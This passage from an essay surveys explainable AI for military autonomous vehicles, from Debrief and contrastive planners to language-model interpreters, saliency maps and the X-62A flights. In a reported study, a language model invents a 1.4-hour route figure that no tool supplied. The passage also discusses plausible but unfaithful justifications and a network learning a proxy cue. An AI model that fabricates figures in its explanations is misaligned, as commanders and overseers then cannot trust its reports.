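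Designers may have an incentive to prefer plausibility. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to build trust, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. This objection seems right for a military vehicle, whose operator needs to know when to distrust it. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that justifications restored trust in a robot better than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed morally with what it had done. Justifications therefore deserve particular care, because a robot might gain the same trust by citing a rule it had never used.

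Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for particular tasks and inputs. The scout's explanations might be reliable for trucks in daylight but not at night, and a commander would want to know that before a night mission. It is hard to work out how to test this for a learned system.

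### The argument that people are black boxes too

Demanding faithful explanations from machines may seem unfair if people cannot provide them. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, brings this objection to the battlefield. Kovite was a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a lawyer in the US Army Reserve. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, give the main academic version. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

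1. People often do not know what produced their decisions, and they make up reasons afterwards without noticing.
2. Armies and courts still let people make grave decisions, and accept the reasons they give.
3. Machines can account for their decisions at least as well as people can.
4. It is therefore a mistake to demand a better account from a machine than from a person.

Kovite argues that explainable AI, if it works, could be more transparent than people and therefore easier to correct, which is a slightly weaker claim than the conclusion.

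Her evidence for the first step comes from psychology. In one experiment, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None of them gave the word pair as the reason, and some talked about the box or their mothers instead. In another, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants noticed only 25% of the switches. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, with remarks such as "I like earrings".

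Kovite also cites studies of patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. Researchers showed a picture of a chicken's foot to the hemisphere that controls one patient's speech, and a picture of a snow shovel to the other hemisphere. The patient pointed to both pictures and explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

More recent evidence suggests that people have better insight into their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people reported how much each feature of the options had counted in their choices. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best fitted their actual choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half correctly reported their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as chance would predict.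 The settings were controlled and very unlike combat, but the choices resemble a lieutenant's choice of route more closely than naming a detergent does. People seem to miss subtle cues but to know a fair amount about how they weighed clear alternatives.

Kovite applies the psychology to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of five incoming American missiles as a false alarm. He gave several reasons, including that a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks the feeling probably drove the decision, but that is a guess. His reasons were good ones that others could check, and they justified the decision whether or not they caused it.

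Kovite's military cases are less persuasive about machines. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they took for men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack there every day for a week, and Kovite argues that an algorithm would have weighed longer-term data. In Kunduz in 2015, the crew of an American gunship asked whether the people outside a building might be civilians. The person directing them replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. The building was a hospital, and the strike killed about 40 civilians. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason so circularly, but a program that stored "Taliban compound" as a fact could have drawn the same inference, and would then have explained it faithfully.

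The third step depends on the software. A planner can report the scores it acted on, whereas Petrov could not report the basis of his decision so directly. If a learned network makes the choice and a second system explains it, evidence is needed that the explanation matches how the network made the choice.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people but rejects the conclusion. He argues that human opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe, whereas AI systems develop quickly, from different data and for different purposes, so their hidden processes may fail in ways nobody has seen before. A sergeant who knows roughly how a tired sentry goes wrong may have no idea how a network will go wrong after last night's software update. Hill accepts that the difference would disappear if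 AI were uniform, changed slowly and became as predictable as people. An army could get closer to that by keeping one version of the software in service for years.

### What a human subordinate adds

A lieutenant's explanation is also only one of several checks on her. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) observes that institutions have developed written rules, training and panels to manage the opacity of human decisions. If she had left the observation post, her captain could train, cross-examine and punish her, and would share most of her concepts. Each of these advantages would be different with a vehicle.

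Machines have one advantage over lieutenants in training, because engineers can copy a correction to every vehicle in the fleet. How well a vehicle can be cross-examined depends on its software. An engineer can rerun a planner's decision a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a lieutenant. But if a language model is making up the reasons, further questions may produce only more rationalization. A lieutenant might lie to protect herself, but her captain can compare her story with what other witnesses saw and what she said an hour earlier.

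Punishment gives a lieutenant a reason to take care, but it can't do that for a vehicle. She also tends to act in line with the reasons she has given. When psychologists later asked participants in the switched-photograph experiment to choose again, those who had defended the wrong photograph tended to pick it, because the reasons they had invented had begun to guide their choices. If a lieutenant tells her captain that she leaves her post only for launchers, he can hold her to it. A separate program that explains a driving network doesn't change how the network drives.

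Shared concepts may be the hardest advantage to reproduce. The captain knows what the lieutenant means by "the truck looked suspicious" and can ask what was suspicious about it. Langley and colleagues require an explainable agent to explain itself in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities, but a network may have reacted to a pattern of pixels that people have no word for. Calling that pattern "suspicious" would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful to what the network did.

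The black-box argument works against anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge from machines. Research by Bonezzi and colleagues, reported by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, found that people also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. But a commander has little reason to accept a machine's rationalization merely because people rationalize too, especially when the army could have bought a vehicle whose decisions are easier to inspect.

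### Whether a machine can justify anything

On one view, a machine can justify its choices if it can apply rules to facts. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an agent whose norms are written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "until". When someone asks about a choice, the agent cites those norms in ordinary language. The agent implements Langley's idea of justified agency, the ability to follow society's norms and explain one's activities in terms of them.

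For the scout, the rule might be "stay at the post until 18:00 unless tracking an identified launcher". The software could show that it identified a launcher at 14:09 and left at 14:10, so it complied with the rule as written. If the planner had also used the rule to reject other plans, citing it would faithfully explain the choice as well as justify it. A soldier does much the same when she cites orders that, like the software's rule, someone else wrote.

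The opposing view is that a machine supplies only the facts and the derivation, and a person does the justifying. Justifying an act involves vouching for the standard used to judge it, as well as applying that standard. Reasons can also conflict. Tracking the launcher was a reason to leave the post, while the unwatched junction and the risk of losing the vehicle were reasons to stay. A program can add up these reasons using the weights somebody gave it, but the result does not show that the weights were right. A soldier can question an order she thinks is wrong, and others can blame her if she follows it anyway.

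When an order has clear conditions, the two views lead to much the same practice. The vehicle reports the rule and the facts, and the commander checks them. The views differ when the dispute is about the rule itself. The software can prove that the truck's score of 0.83 was above the threshold of 0.80. But if the commander's superior asks why 0.80 was good enough to leave a junction unwatched, a person will have to defend that threshold.

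## How a vehicle that plans can answer questions about its plan

A vehicle can report the rule and the facts behind a choice only if its software recorded them or can work them out again. Researchers first built such software for military simulations, whose users needed to check that a computer-controlled pilot or platoon behaved as trained people would.

### Questioning a simulated pilot

TacAir-Soar was a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an addition that answered questions about the program's decisions after a mission. In the main example, the simulated pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. An E-2C, a radar plane that watches the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the aircraft is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and returns to its patrol.

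Debrief then displays a summary of the mission. The user selects a line such as "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation. During the mission, Debrief stored each important decision and what had changed in the pilot's picture of the situation since the previous one. It uses these records to rebuild the situation at the moment the pilot started using weapons. It gives a copy of this situation to the software that made the decision, with the simulated sensors and controls disconnected, and checks that the software makes the same decision again.

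Next, Debrief deletes one fact from the copy and reruns the decision. The fact belongs in the explanation only if the software no longer chooses to use weapons. Explaining this decision took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. The reply gave the choice of an intercept path as one reason. It also listed flying towards the enemy to reduce the distance as something the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances.

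The explanation also referred to the rules of engagement, which set the conditions under which a fighter may attack. The user could ask why the pilot thought it had met them. Debrief finds the step at which the pilot reached that conclusion and tests it in the same way. Its answer was that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from the E-2C. A commander would probably find this answer more useful than the first, because investigators can check each of those facts against other records.

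Debrief's explanations are likely to be faithful because the software that made the decision also supplies the evidence about it. But deleting facts one at a time can miss some of the reasons for a decision. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may overlook a decision's dependence on something being absent, such as when a pilot fires because no airliner is nearby, unless programmers make the software record the absence. The method would also fail where either of two facts was enough. If the rules had accepted either electronic identification or confirmation from the E-2C, deleting one of them would not have changed the decision, so the explanation would have left out both.

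Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried the system and found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though Johnson reports no figures. They did not much mind the system's clumsy English, but they kept wanting to challenge statements in the explanations, so Johnson added questions about beliefs.

### A log without reasons

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a simpler system in Full Spectrum Command, a game for training US Army captains to command a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. The captain gave each platoon a task, and the software divided it up. To clear a building, for example, one squad would secure the perimeter before the others assaulted the building floor by floor and room by room. The game logged every shot and every change to a unit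 or task, which could produce tens of thousands of entries in one mission.

During the replay, the captain could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, the mission's status, and the platoon's organization, size and remaining ammunition. None of the questions was about why the soldiers acted as they did. The software could report that securing the perimeter came before the assault, but it couldn't explain the order, because programmers had written the steps as a fixed procedure without recording their purpose. Van Lent and colleagues suggest replacing the procedure with a planner that works out the steps from basic principles, so that the software could answer "why" questions by retracing its reasoning.

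Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. This did little harm in a game. With a real vehicle, departures from doctrine are among the most important things for a commander to know. A manufacturer that controls the menu of questions could leave out those that would reveal them, so an army would be wise to insist on access to the underlying log.

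### What an explainable agent needs

Langley and colleagues treat these two systems as the closest forerunners of explainable agency. They credit both with handling questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, although van Lent and colleagues state that their system, unlike Debrief, ran no "what if" simulations. The main shortcoming they see is that both programs applied stored knowledge to events as they arose and did not make plans of their own. The robot that Langley and colleagues have in mind plans a military mission, carries it out with little or no contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They require four abilities of it:

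- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose as it did.
- It can report what it actually did, in as much detail as the questioner wants, and relate those actions to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, what it would have done in other situations, and which course looks better in hindsight.
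- It can express all this in concepts that people use.

To have these abilities, the robot needs three components. The first is a way of representing its options and its criteria for choosing, in terms that can be translated for a person. The second is an episodic memory, a record of what it considered, did and encountered during the mission. The third is software that interprets a question, finds the relevant part of the record and turns it into an answer. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities, though they thought most of the technology existed separately.

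Debrief could search its memory. But a commander may ask about an alternative that the vehicle never considered, which the memory would not contain. A planner can deal with this by solving the problem again.

### Answering "why A rather than B?"

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, began by studying what people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They classified about 90% of the questions as contrastive. That figure depends on how they read the largest group, 75 questions about why a plan included some action, which they took to mean "rather than leaving it out". Lipton found this kind of vague foil unhelpful, but a planner can still use it. If the software forbids the action and plans again, the new plan shows what would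 have replaced it.

The user asks why the plan does A rather than B. The software turns B into a constraint, such as "use the northern bridge" or "reach the ford before the farm", and the same planner solves the problem again with that constraint added. The user then compares the new plan with the original. If the new plan is worse, the difference is the reason for choosing A. If no plan can satisfy the constraint, the reason is whatever rule or physical limit B breaks. The user can keep adding constraints until a plan seems satisfactory.

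Here is an invented example. An unarmed supply vehicle has two routes to a forward position. Route 1 takes 40 minutes with an exposure of 0.30, meaning an estimated 30% chance that the enemy detects the vehicle. Route 2 takes 50 minutes with an exposure of 0.12. The planner picks the route with the lowest cost:

cost = time in minutes + *w* × exposure

The weight *w* is the delay, in minutes, that is as bad as certain detection. At *w* = 100, each extra percentage point of exposure counts as one minute of delay.

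| | Time | Exposure | Cost at *w* = 40 | Cost at *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 40 | 0.30 | 52 | 70 |
| Route 2 | 50 | 0.12 | 54.8 | 62 |

With *w* set to 100, the vehicle takes route 2. The commander, who wants the supplies quickly, asks why it did not take route 1. The software adds the constraint "use route 1", plans again and gets a cost of 70. It can reply that route 1 would save 10 minutes but add 0.18 to the exposure, which counts as 18 minutes, so route 1 is worse by 8 minutes overall.

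The software can also work out what would have changed the choice. The two routes have equal totals when 40 + 0.30*w* = 50 + 0.12*w*, so 0.18*w* = 10 and *w* is about 55.6. Below that value, the vehicle would take route 1. For a commander who doubts the exposure estimate, the software can calculate that the vehicle would have chosen route 1 at *w* = 100 if that route's exposure had been below 0.22. A scout who had just driven the route might know whether exposure that low was realistic.

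Suppose the order had also prohibited any route with an exposure above 0.25. The vehicle would then reply that route 1 breaks the limit whatever the value of *w*. A commander should know whether a route was rejected for its score or for breaking a limit, because a worse score may be acceptable in an emergency, but exceeding a limit requires approval from someone with the authority to waive it.

The software's explanation of the choice is complete, but it takes *w* as given. As with the scout's threshold of 0.80, whoever set *w* has to justify it. That may have been an engineer who needed a default or a staff officer who tuned the vehicle for an earlier operation, and the commander may never have seen the number. The order in the casualty evacuation, to put concealment ahead of speed, contained no number. Read strictly, it would make the vehicle take the better-hidden route however long it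 took. With *w* at 100, the supply vehicle would accept up to 18 minutes of delay to stay on route 2. Neither is obviously what a commander means by "ahead of", so it would make sense to agree during the back-brief on how much delay a given gain in concealment is worth.

### What solving again leaves out

Krarup and colleagues point out that this method explains the planner's model of the problem, but not how the planner searched for a solution. This matters when the user's alternative turns out to be better. Suppose the commander asks why the supply vehicle didn't start on route 1 and cross to route 2 at a quarry, and the planner finds that this takes 43 minutes with an exposure of 0.15. At *w* = 100 the cost is 58, which is lower than the chosen route's 62, so there is no good reason for the original choice. The correct answer to the commander is that the planner ran out of time before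 it reached the combined route, as often happens on large problems.

A reply that no plan satisfies the constraint may mean that none exists, or only that the planner stopped before completing its search. The commander should find out which before telling a superior that something was impossible.

The commander and the software also need a shared vocabulary. If the planner's model has no term for darkness, the commander can't ask why the vehicle didn't wait for nightfall, but would at least learn that the plan didn't account for the time of day.

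Sometimes the commander and the vehicle have conflicting information, for example about whether a bridge is standing. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a technique called model reconciliation, in which the software looks for a small correction to the person's understanding of the situation that would lead them to the same plan. The commander may only need to be told that the bridge is down. The survey contrasts this with Krarup's approach, in which the user's constraints change the planner's problem instead. A military system would need both, because the vehicle's information about the bridge may be wrong.

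To explain a decision after a mission, the software must also solve the planning problem as it stood when the vehicle made that decision. If engineers rerun the decision with a newer planner, or with a map that now shows a fallen tree, they learn what the vehicle would do today. This helps them plan the next mission but may wrongly explain the vehicle's choice on the last one. The episodic memory therefore has to store the settings, including *w*, as well as the events.

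### Goals that conflict

Langley's commander asked about a high-priority goal that the robot had dropped, not about a route. In such a case, the commander wants to know what made the goal impossible or too demanding. One kind of answer is a minimal unsolvable subset, a group of goals that the vehicle cannot achieve together, although it could achieve the rest if it dropped any one of them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match. Dinner and the match conflict, but shopping does not contribute to the problem. The planner can also compute what to give up to make the rest possible, in this case either dinner or the match.

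The computation does not determine which goal to give up. In their experiment, 131 people recruited online planned a much harder afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. The software could work out which goals excluded each other, but only the participants knew how many points each goal was worth, so only they could judge what to sacrifice. A commander might prefer to divide the work the same way before a mission, with people judging the value of the goals, but the vehicle needs those values on board once it is out of contact.

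### Language models as interpreters

Few commanders will write constraints in a planner's formal language. Debrief and Full Spectrum Command used menus to avoid this problem. In more recent systems, a language model translates the question for the planner, the planner does the calculation, and the language model puts the result into ordinary English.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared this arrangement with a menu. About half their participants could type any question or pick one that the language model suggested, and the others chose from fixed questions and got answers in fixed wording. The first group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the second 20.5, not a significant difference, but the first group rated the explanations as more helpful. They also took 62% of their questions from the suggestions, so the freedom to ask anything mattered less than one might expect. In an earlier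 pilot study, people had struggled to think of questions.

When the researchers checked 100 of the typed or selected questions by hand, the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the failures led to a request for clarification or a reply that wrongly skipped the planner. The researchers did not measure how accurately the model summarized the planner's answers. Errors in these summaries could be more dangerous, since a commander can rephrase a misunderstood question but has no easy way to notice that a fluent summary has changed the result.

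Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, tested answers to questions about a vehicle's plan. Their civilian planner chooses routes for a simulated rover, modelled on NASA's VIPER, that must drill at three sites on the Moon and reach its exit point within 24 hours. A language model receives a scientist's question, reruns the planner with different conditions if necessary, and reports the outcome. The chosen plan takes 20.15 hours. When the researchers forced the rover to visit the sites in a different order, the new plan took 24.45 hours. A scientist who asked why the rover didn't use that order could be told that it breaks the time limit.

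The team put 115 questions to four versions of the assistant, all built on GPT-5.4. When the model had only the question, 26.7% of its answers were faithful, meaning that the planner's outputs or the mission documents supported their claims. The figure rose to 72.6% when the model could run the planner, and to 90.9% when it could also look up the documents, the planner's code and its saved results. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 87.8% of the time on a sample of 50. The improvement is far too large for grading errors to explain, but the exact figure of 90.9% is less certain.

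The team also swapped the roles, so that Opus answered and GPT-5.4 graded. The scores were lower, but GPT-5.4's grades matched the human labels no better than chance, so the scores are poor evidence about Opus. One of Opus's errors is more informative. Asked about the remaining time, Opus added that one section of the route contributed 1.4 hours of the margin. No tool had given it that number, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

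The assistant was consistent when it looked up a fact or ran a new plan, but its answers to "how" and "why" questions varied with the wording. The planner selects candidate drilling sites using a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. When asked in different ways how the planner weighs the two, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes said that uncertainty only breaks ties. This question is the lunar equivalent of asking about *w*. Ho and colleagues found that such failures occurred on topics that the planner's software handled but the documents did not explain, so better documentation might fix many of them. They also forbade the model to mention reward functions, to suit scientists. A military version would need to drop that rule, because a commander who wants to know what the vehicle was trying to maximize needs to know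 its reward function.

Two plans are easiest to compare in words when one is better on every measure. In an example from *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a language model rewrites a structured comparison of two robot plans and calls one "cheaper, faster, shorter, and better". That plan takes 28.20 time units and has 12 tasks, while the other takes 40.35 and has 18, so "better" is hardly controversial. Neither of the supply vehicle's routes is better on both time and exposure. If a language model called route 2 "better", the description would omit the weight, *w*, that made it so. The report should give the time, the exposure and the value of *w*.

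### An underwater vehicle and an expert's commentary

All these methods need access to the software that made the choice. A manufacturer may not provide it, or the vehicle may run on a learned policy that nobody can read in this way. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes another approach, a chat interface for uncrewed underwater vehicles called MIRIAM. The interface received funding from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The operator can type questions during a live mission, and the chat appears next to a map of the vehicle's predicted path.

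An expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that lead to possible reasons. When an operator asks why something is happening, the program compares the tree with the vehicle's current status and mission history, and returns the reasons that fit, each with a probability. It reports a probability above 80% as high confidence, one between 40% and 80% as medium, and anything lower as low.

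In one sample conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. The program gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing to get a GPS fix, since it can't receive the signal underwater, or it may be moving to the depth its plan treats as safe. When the operator asks again later, after more information has come in, the program answers with high confidence that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix. In another conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is not getting a fix, and the program answers that the vehicle isn't allowed to get one on its way to the next point.

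These answers can be very useful. They come on demand, and they use operators' terms because the expert is an operator too. The method works with any control software, so a navy could use it for vehicles from different manufacturers. Most of the time, a vehicle probably surfaces for the reasons an experienced operator would expect.

The tree contains the expert's account of the vehicle, and the software that steers the vehicle does not use it. Suppose a faulty depth sensor makes the vehicle climb. If the expert never saw that happen, the tree has no branch for it, and the program may report a GPS fix with high confidence because the timing fits. The percentage measures how well each reason in the tree matches the available information, not the chance that the true reason is missing from the tree. An update to the control software could also change why the vehicle surfaces without changing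 the tree.

The answers are therefore plausible, but they are faithful only when the expert is right about the software. Engineers could test this by comparing MIRIAM's answers with the control software's log on missions that include deliberate faults. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present no such comparison, and they left user evaluations for later work. A subsequent study compared how well different styles of explanation build accurate mental models. Informal feedback suggested that words such as "likely" might reduce users' confidence in the system, which would be desirable in the case of the faulty sensor.

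*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a more automated way to explain an agent from the outside. The method records the agent's situations and actions, fits a simple model to that behaviour, and uses a language model to turn the simple model into an explanation. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's future actions more accurately, so the explanations capture something real about its behaviour. They could still name the wrong cause if two possible causes usually occur together. For example, a vehicle that always surfaces at the start of a survey may do so because the survey is starting or because its battery is at a certain level by then, and the cause will become clear only when one happens without the other.

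### Several drones at once

An operator supervising a swarm may not have time to ask questions. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied an interface for civilian emergency searches that displays explanations without the operator having to ask. For instance, if a drone detects mist, it flies lower and slower, and the map shows a message about the mist and the drone's response.

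Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds and combined simulated flights with prepared video. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the workers understood both events if the interface showed only a short label next to each drone, compared with 48% if it showed a detailed box of reasons, flight changes and camera images. Each percentage comes from a small group because the workers were divided among the five videos, but their comments support the finding, and the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

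Short explanations did not help people notice mistakes. In one video, a drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person, and five of the seven experts believed that a person was there. In the video with short labels, all seven found a real person whom one drone had detected, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no video without explanations for comparison. Poor visibility may also have contributed, since ten participants who saw the drone follow the wrong object complained that things in the video were hard to recognize.

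To save the operator's attention, the interface left out the detailed box whenever a drone was confident in its decision. This was a weakness, because the operator had the least evidence to check when a drone was confidently wrong. The researchers suggest giving priority to explanations of actions that could endanger the mission, and prompting the operator to look at the video when a drone is unsure. The first suggestion would help the operator catch some confident mistakes, if someone has worked out in advance which actions are dangerous.

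Each message also covered only one drone. A commander with four drones might ask why the one with the weakest battery went to track a person while another with more charge stayed on its search pattern. To answer, the software would need a record of how the drones divided the work, or a planner that could redo the plan with the two drones' tasks swapped.

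## Whether a learned system's stated reasons are its real ones

If a learned policy had flown those drones, the software would have had no plan to redo and no tasks to swap. Its network might have scored turning back at 0.62 and flying on at 0.38. A drone could log all the numbers the network computed, millions for each decision, and investigators would have a complete record of how the network produced the scores, but no reasons for the choice.

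The reward function would not help much in finding the network's real reasons. Engineers use it to adjust the network during training, but the network does not use it in flight. Suppose they reward a survey drone for getting home before its battery runs out. In training, a weak radio signal usually means that the drone is far from base and short of charge, so the network may learn to turn back whenever the signal weakens. Nobody could distinguish this from a response to the battery during training. If the engineers later add a program that states the drone's reasons, it may well report a low battery, because that is what they meant the drone to respond to.

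### Explanations built around a network

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a programme on this problem. Its solicitation called the problem "to some extent, the result of AI's success", according to Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself*. People could trace the steps of older AI systems, but the learned systems that replaced them worked better and were harder to follow. DARPA wanted users to get answers to questions such as "why did you do that" and "when do you fail", Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* reported.

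Gunning and Aha describe the intended military use in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. An operator sends autonomous systems on a series of missions, reviews an explanation of their behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate to them next. Six of the programme's 11 development teams worked on this problem, and the other five worked only on tools for intelligence analysts.

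Several teams used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image by how much they influenced the network. One way to make such a map is to cover each small patch of the image in turn and measure how much the output changes. If covering a bridge lowers the network's score for turning back from 0.90 to 0.20, the bridge is brightly coloured on the map. This shows the commander that the bridge influenced the network, but not whether the network responded to it as an obstacle, a landmark or a likely place for an ambush.

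Some maps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what trained networks had learned by replacing the numbers adjusted in training with random ones. Some widely used methods still produced much the same maps, which mostly picked out the edges of objects. Such a map can look convincing because people notice those edges too.

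Engineers can also fit a simpler model, such as a short set of rules, to the network's recorded behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues did. In DARPA's programme, the Palo Alto Research Center did this for a simulated drone, aiming to build policies that matched the ones the drone had learned but that operators could read.

The usual measure of such a copy is how often it agrees with the original. A copy that matches 9,600 of 10,000 recorded decisions may still differ from the original in most of the unusual situations that commanders ask about. The copy can also be based on the wrong cause. For example, its rule for a survey drone might be "turn back below 25% charge" when the drone's network responds to the radio signal.

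A causal model comes closer to the cause of a decision because engineers build it from experiments on the network instead of passive records. Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* describes CAMEL, a system the company developed under DARPA's programme. Users name concepts that matter to them, and the program adds or removes each one to test how the network responds. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player could ask why an agent had attacked and read that it would have retreated if a certain enemy's health "had been 50% higher". The company reports that players with these explanations understood the agent better and scored more points, but gives no figures.

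Someone can check an answer of that kind by raising the enemy's health and watching whether the agent retreats. But the answer is limited to the concepts on the model's list. If nobody had included radio signal strength, a causal model of the survey drone would attribute the turn to something else.

The remaining option is to build a policy that people can read from the start. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) argues that decision trees and similar rules for air combat, though easy to interpret, cannot cover every situation in a fight. Hybrid designs keep some of the readability. Oregon State University's team let programmers write an ordinary program that left certain decisions open, and a network then learned to make them. In another design, for dogfights, a network only selects which of three controllers, each with its own combat style, flies the aircraft.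 Investigators could see from a log when the network changed style, but they would still not know why it did.

It is unclear how much performance an army would lose by insisting on readable policies. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off with a graph in which deep learning is the most accurate method and the least explainable, but they call the graph "notional", meaning that it plots no measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the trade-off is often a myth, especially where the data consist of meaningful quantities. By her argument, the drone's decision to turn back is a good candidate for a readable policy, because it depends on charge, distance, wind and signal strength, which a short rule can combine. This holds even if the drone needs a neural network to interpret its camera.

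### What DARPA's programme delivered

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and produced the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a free collection of software that includes methods for both image analysis and learned decision policies. The toolkit later moved to a Pentagon programme for testing AI. In *CDAO JATIC*, Kitware, a software company that maintains the toolkit, describes it as currently focused on computer vision and centred on saliency maps. It is therefore better suited to explaining why a network labelled a truck as a launcher than why a vehicle left its post.

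Little of the early work involved real vehicles. The autonomy teams demonstrated their methods mainly on Atari games, StarCraft II, and simulated cars, robots and drones. That was reasonable for research, since a simulator allows thousands of trials, but it includes problems such as a dirty lens or a jammed radio only if someone programs them in.

The evaluation plan also lacked a direct test of faithfulness. The evaluators were to measure whether people found an explanation good and satisfying, understood the system, performed their task better, and trusted the system when they should. As with the tests that Langley and colleagues propose, the closest check on faithfulness is whether users can predict the system's behaviour in new situations. This would catch the false rule about the battery only if the new situations included a drone with low charge and a strong signal, or one with high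 charge and a weak signal.

### The learned pilots of the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has carried some of the best-documented learned policies in military aviation. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. More recently, an agent used live infrared data to steer the aircraft and completed 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*.

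In 2025, students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew with agents that had learned to evade simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Most manoeuvres looked familiar, but some did not match any evasion technique a fighter pilot would recognize. First Lieutenant James Wang told Aerospace America that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. If a lieutenant had flown the agent's turn, her instructor would have asked her about it after landing.

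The public accounts describe people discussing the agent among themselves. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer who worked on the dogfights describes debriefs where company staff and test pilots considered whether pilots could anticipate and understand the agent's decisions. Pilots complained that one version closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb for controlling the approach. The engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved. The engineers could make this correction without finding out why the agent had been so aggressive.

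None of Shield AI, Kohler and Aerospace America describes a way to ask an agent for its reasons, though unpublished or classified tools may exist. Lockheed Martin, which developed the missile-evasion agents with the school, has part of what such questioning would need. Its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* says that engineers can recreate in simulation how an agent behaved on a real flight, and that they use this to debug and update the agents. They could also use it to replay the odd left turn with the missile coming from another direction and see what changed.

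The flights relied on limits for safety. The Air Current reports that the aircraft monitors more than 200 of them. When it approaches one, it disengages the experimental software, steadies itself and hands control to a safety pilot. This protects the crew whether or not anyone understands the agent, and on a test flight it may protect them better than an explanation would. But such limits only keep an aircraft within a safe range of flight, so a commander cannot use them to judge whether a drone that flew safely had a good reason to abandon its survey.

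### Changing the cited factor

If a stated reason caused a choice, removing it should usually make the choice less likely. Engineers can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the cited factor in a simulated replay and seeing whether the vehicle still does the same thing. Debrief tested facts about the simulated pilot in much the same way.

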